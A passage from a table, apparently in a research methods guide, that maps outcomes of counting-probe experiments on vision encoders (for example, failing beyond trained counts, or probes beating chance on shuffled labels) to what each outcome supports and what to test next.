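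| The probe passes on counts 1 to 8 and fails on 9 to 12 | The readout works within the range it trained on | Whether a detector for single objects, summed over patches, still gives the right total, as it did for Pang and colleagues |
| The probe passes on black discs and fails on new shapes and backgrounds | The readout works for one style of drawing | The correlation and the recalibrated score |
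| The probe fails, fine-tuning passes and the from-scratch network fails | The pre-trained weights are a good starting point for learning the task | A more flexible readout, since the count may be present in another form. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025), a probe on PaliGemma 2's image features scored 51%, and up to 99% after the language model had processed them |
| Fine-tuning passes and so does the from-scratch network | 1,000 labels are enough to learn the task, with no evidence that pre-training helped | The same comparison with 100 labels |
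| Everything fails, including fine-tuning | None about the encoder, because the task may be too hard or badly drawn | Whether people can do it |
| The network passes on both photographic datasets and nothing else | The features transfer to new photographs | A narrower claim |
| The probe does better than chance on shuffled labels | None, and the other results are suspect too | The code and the data split |
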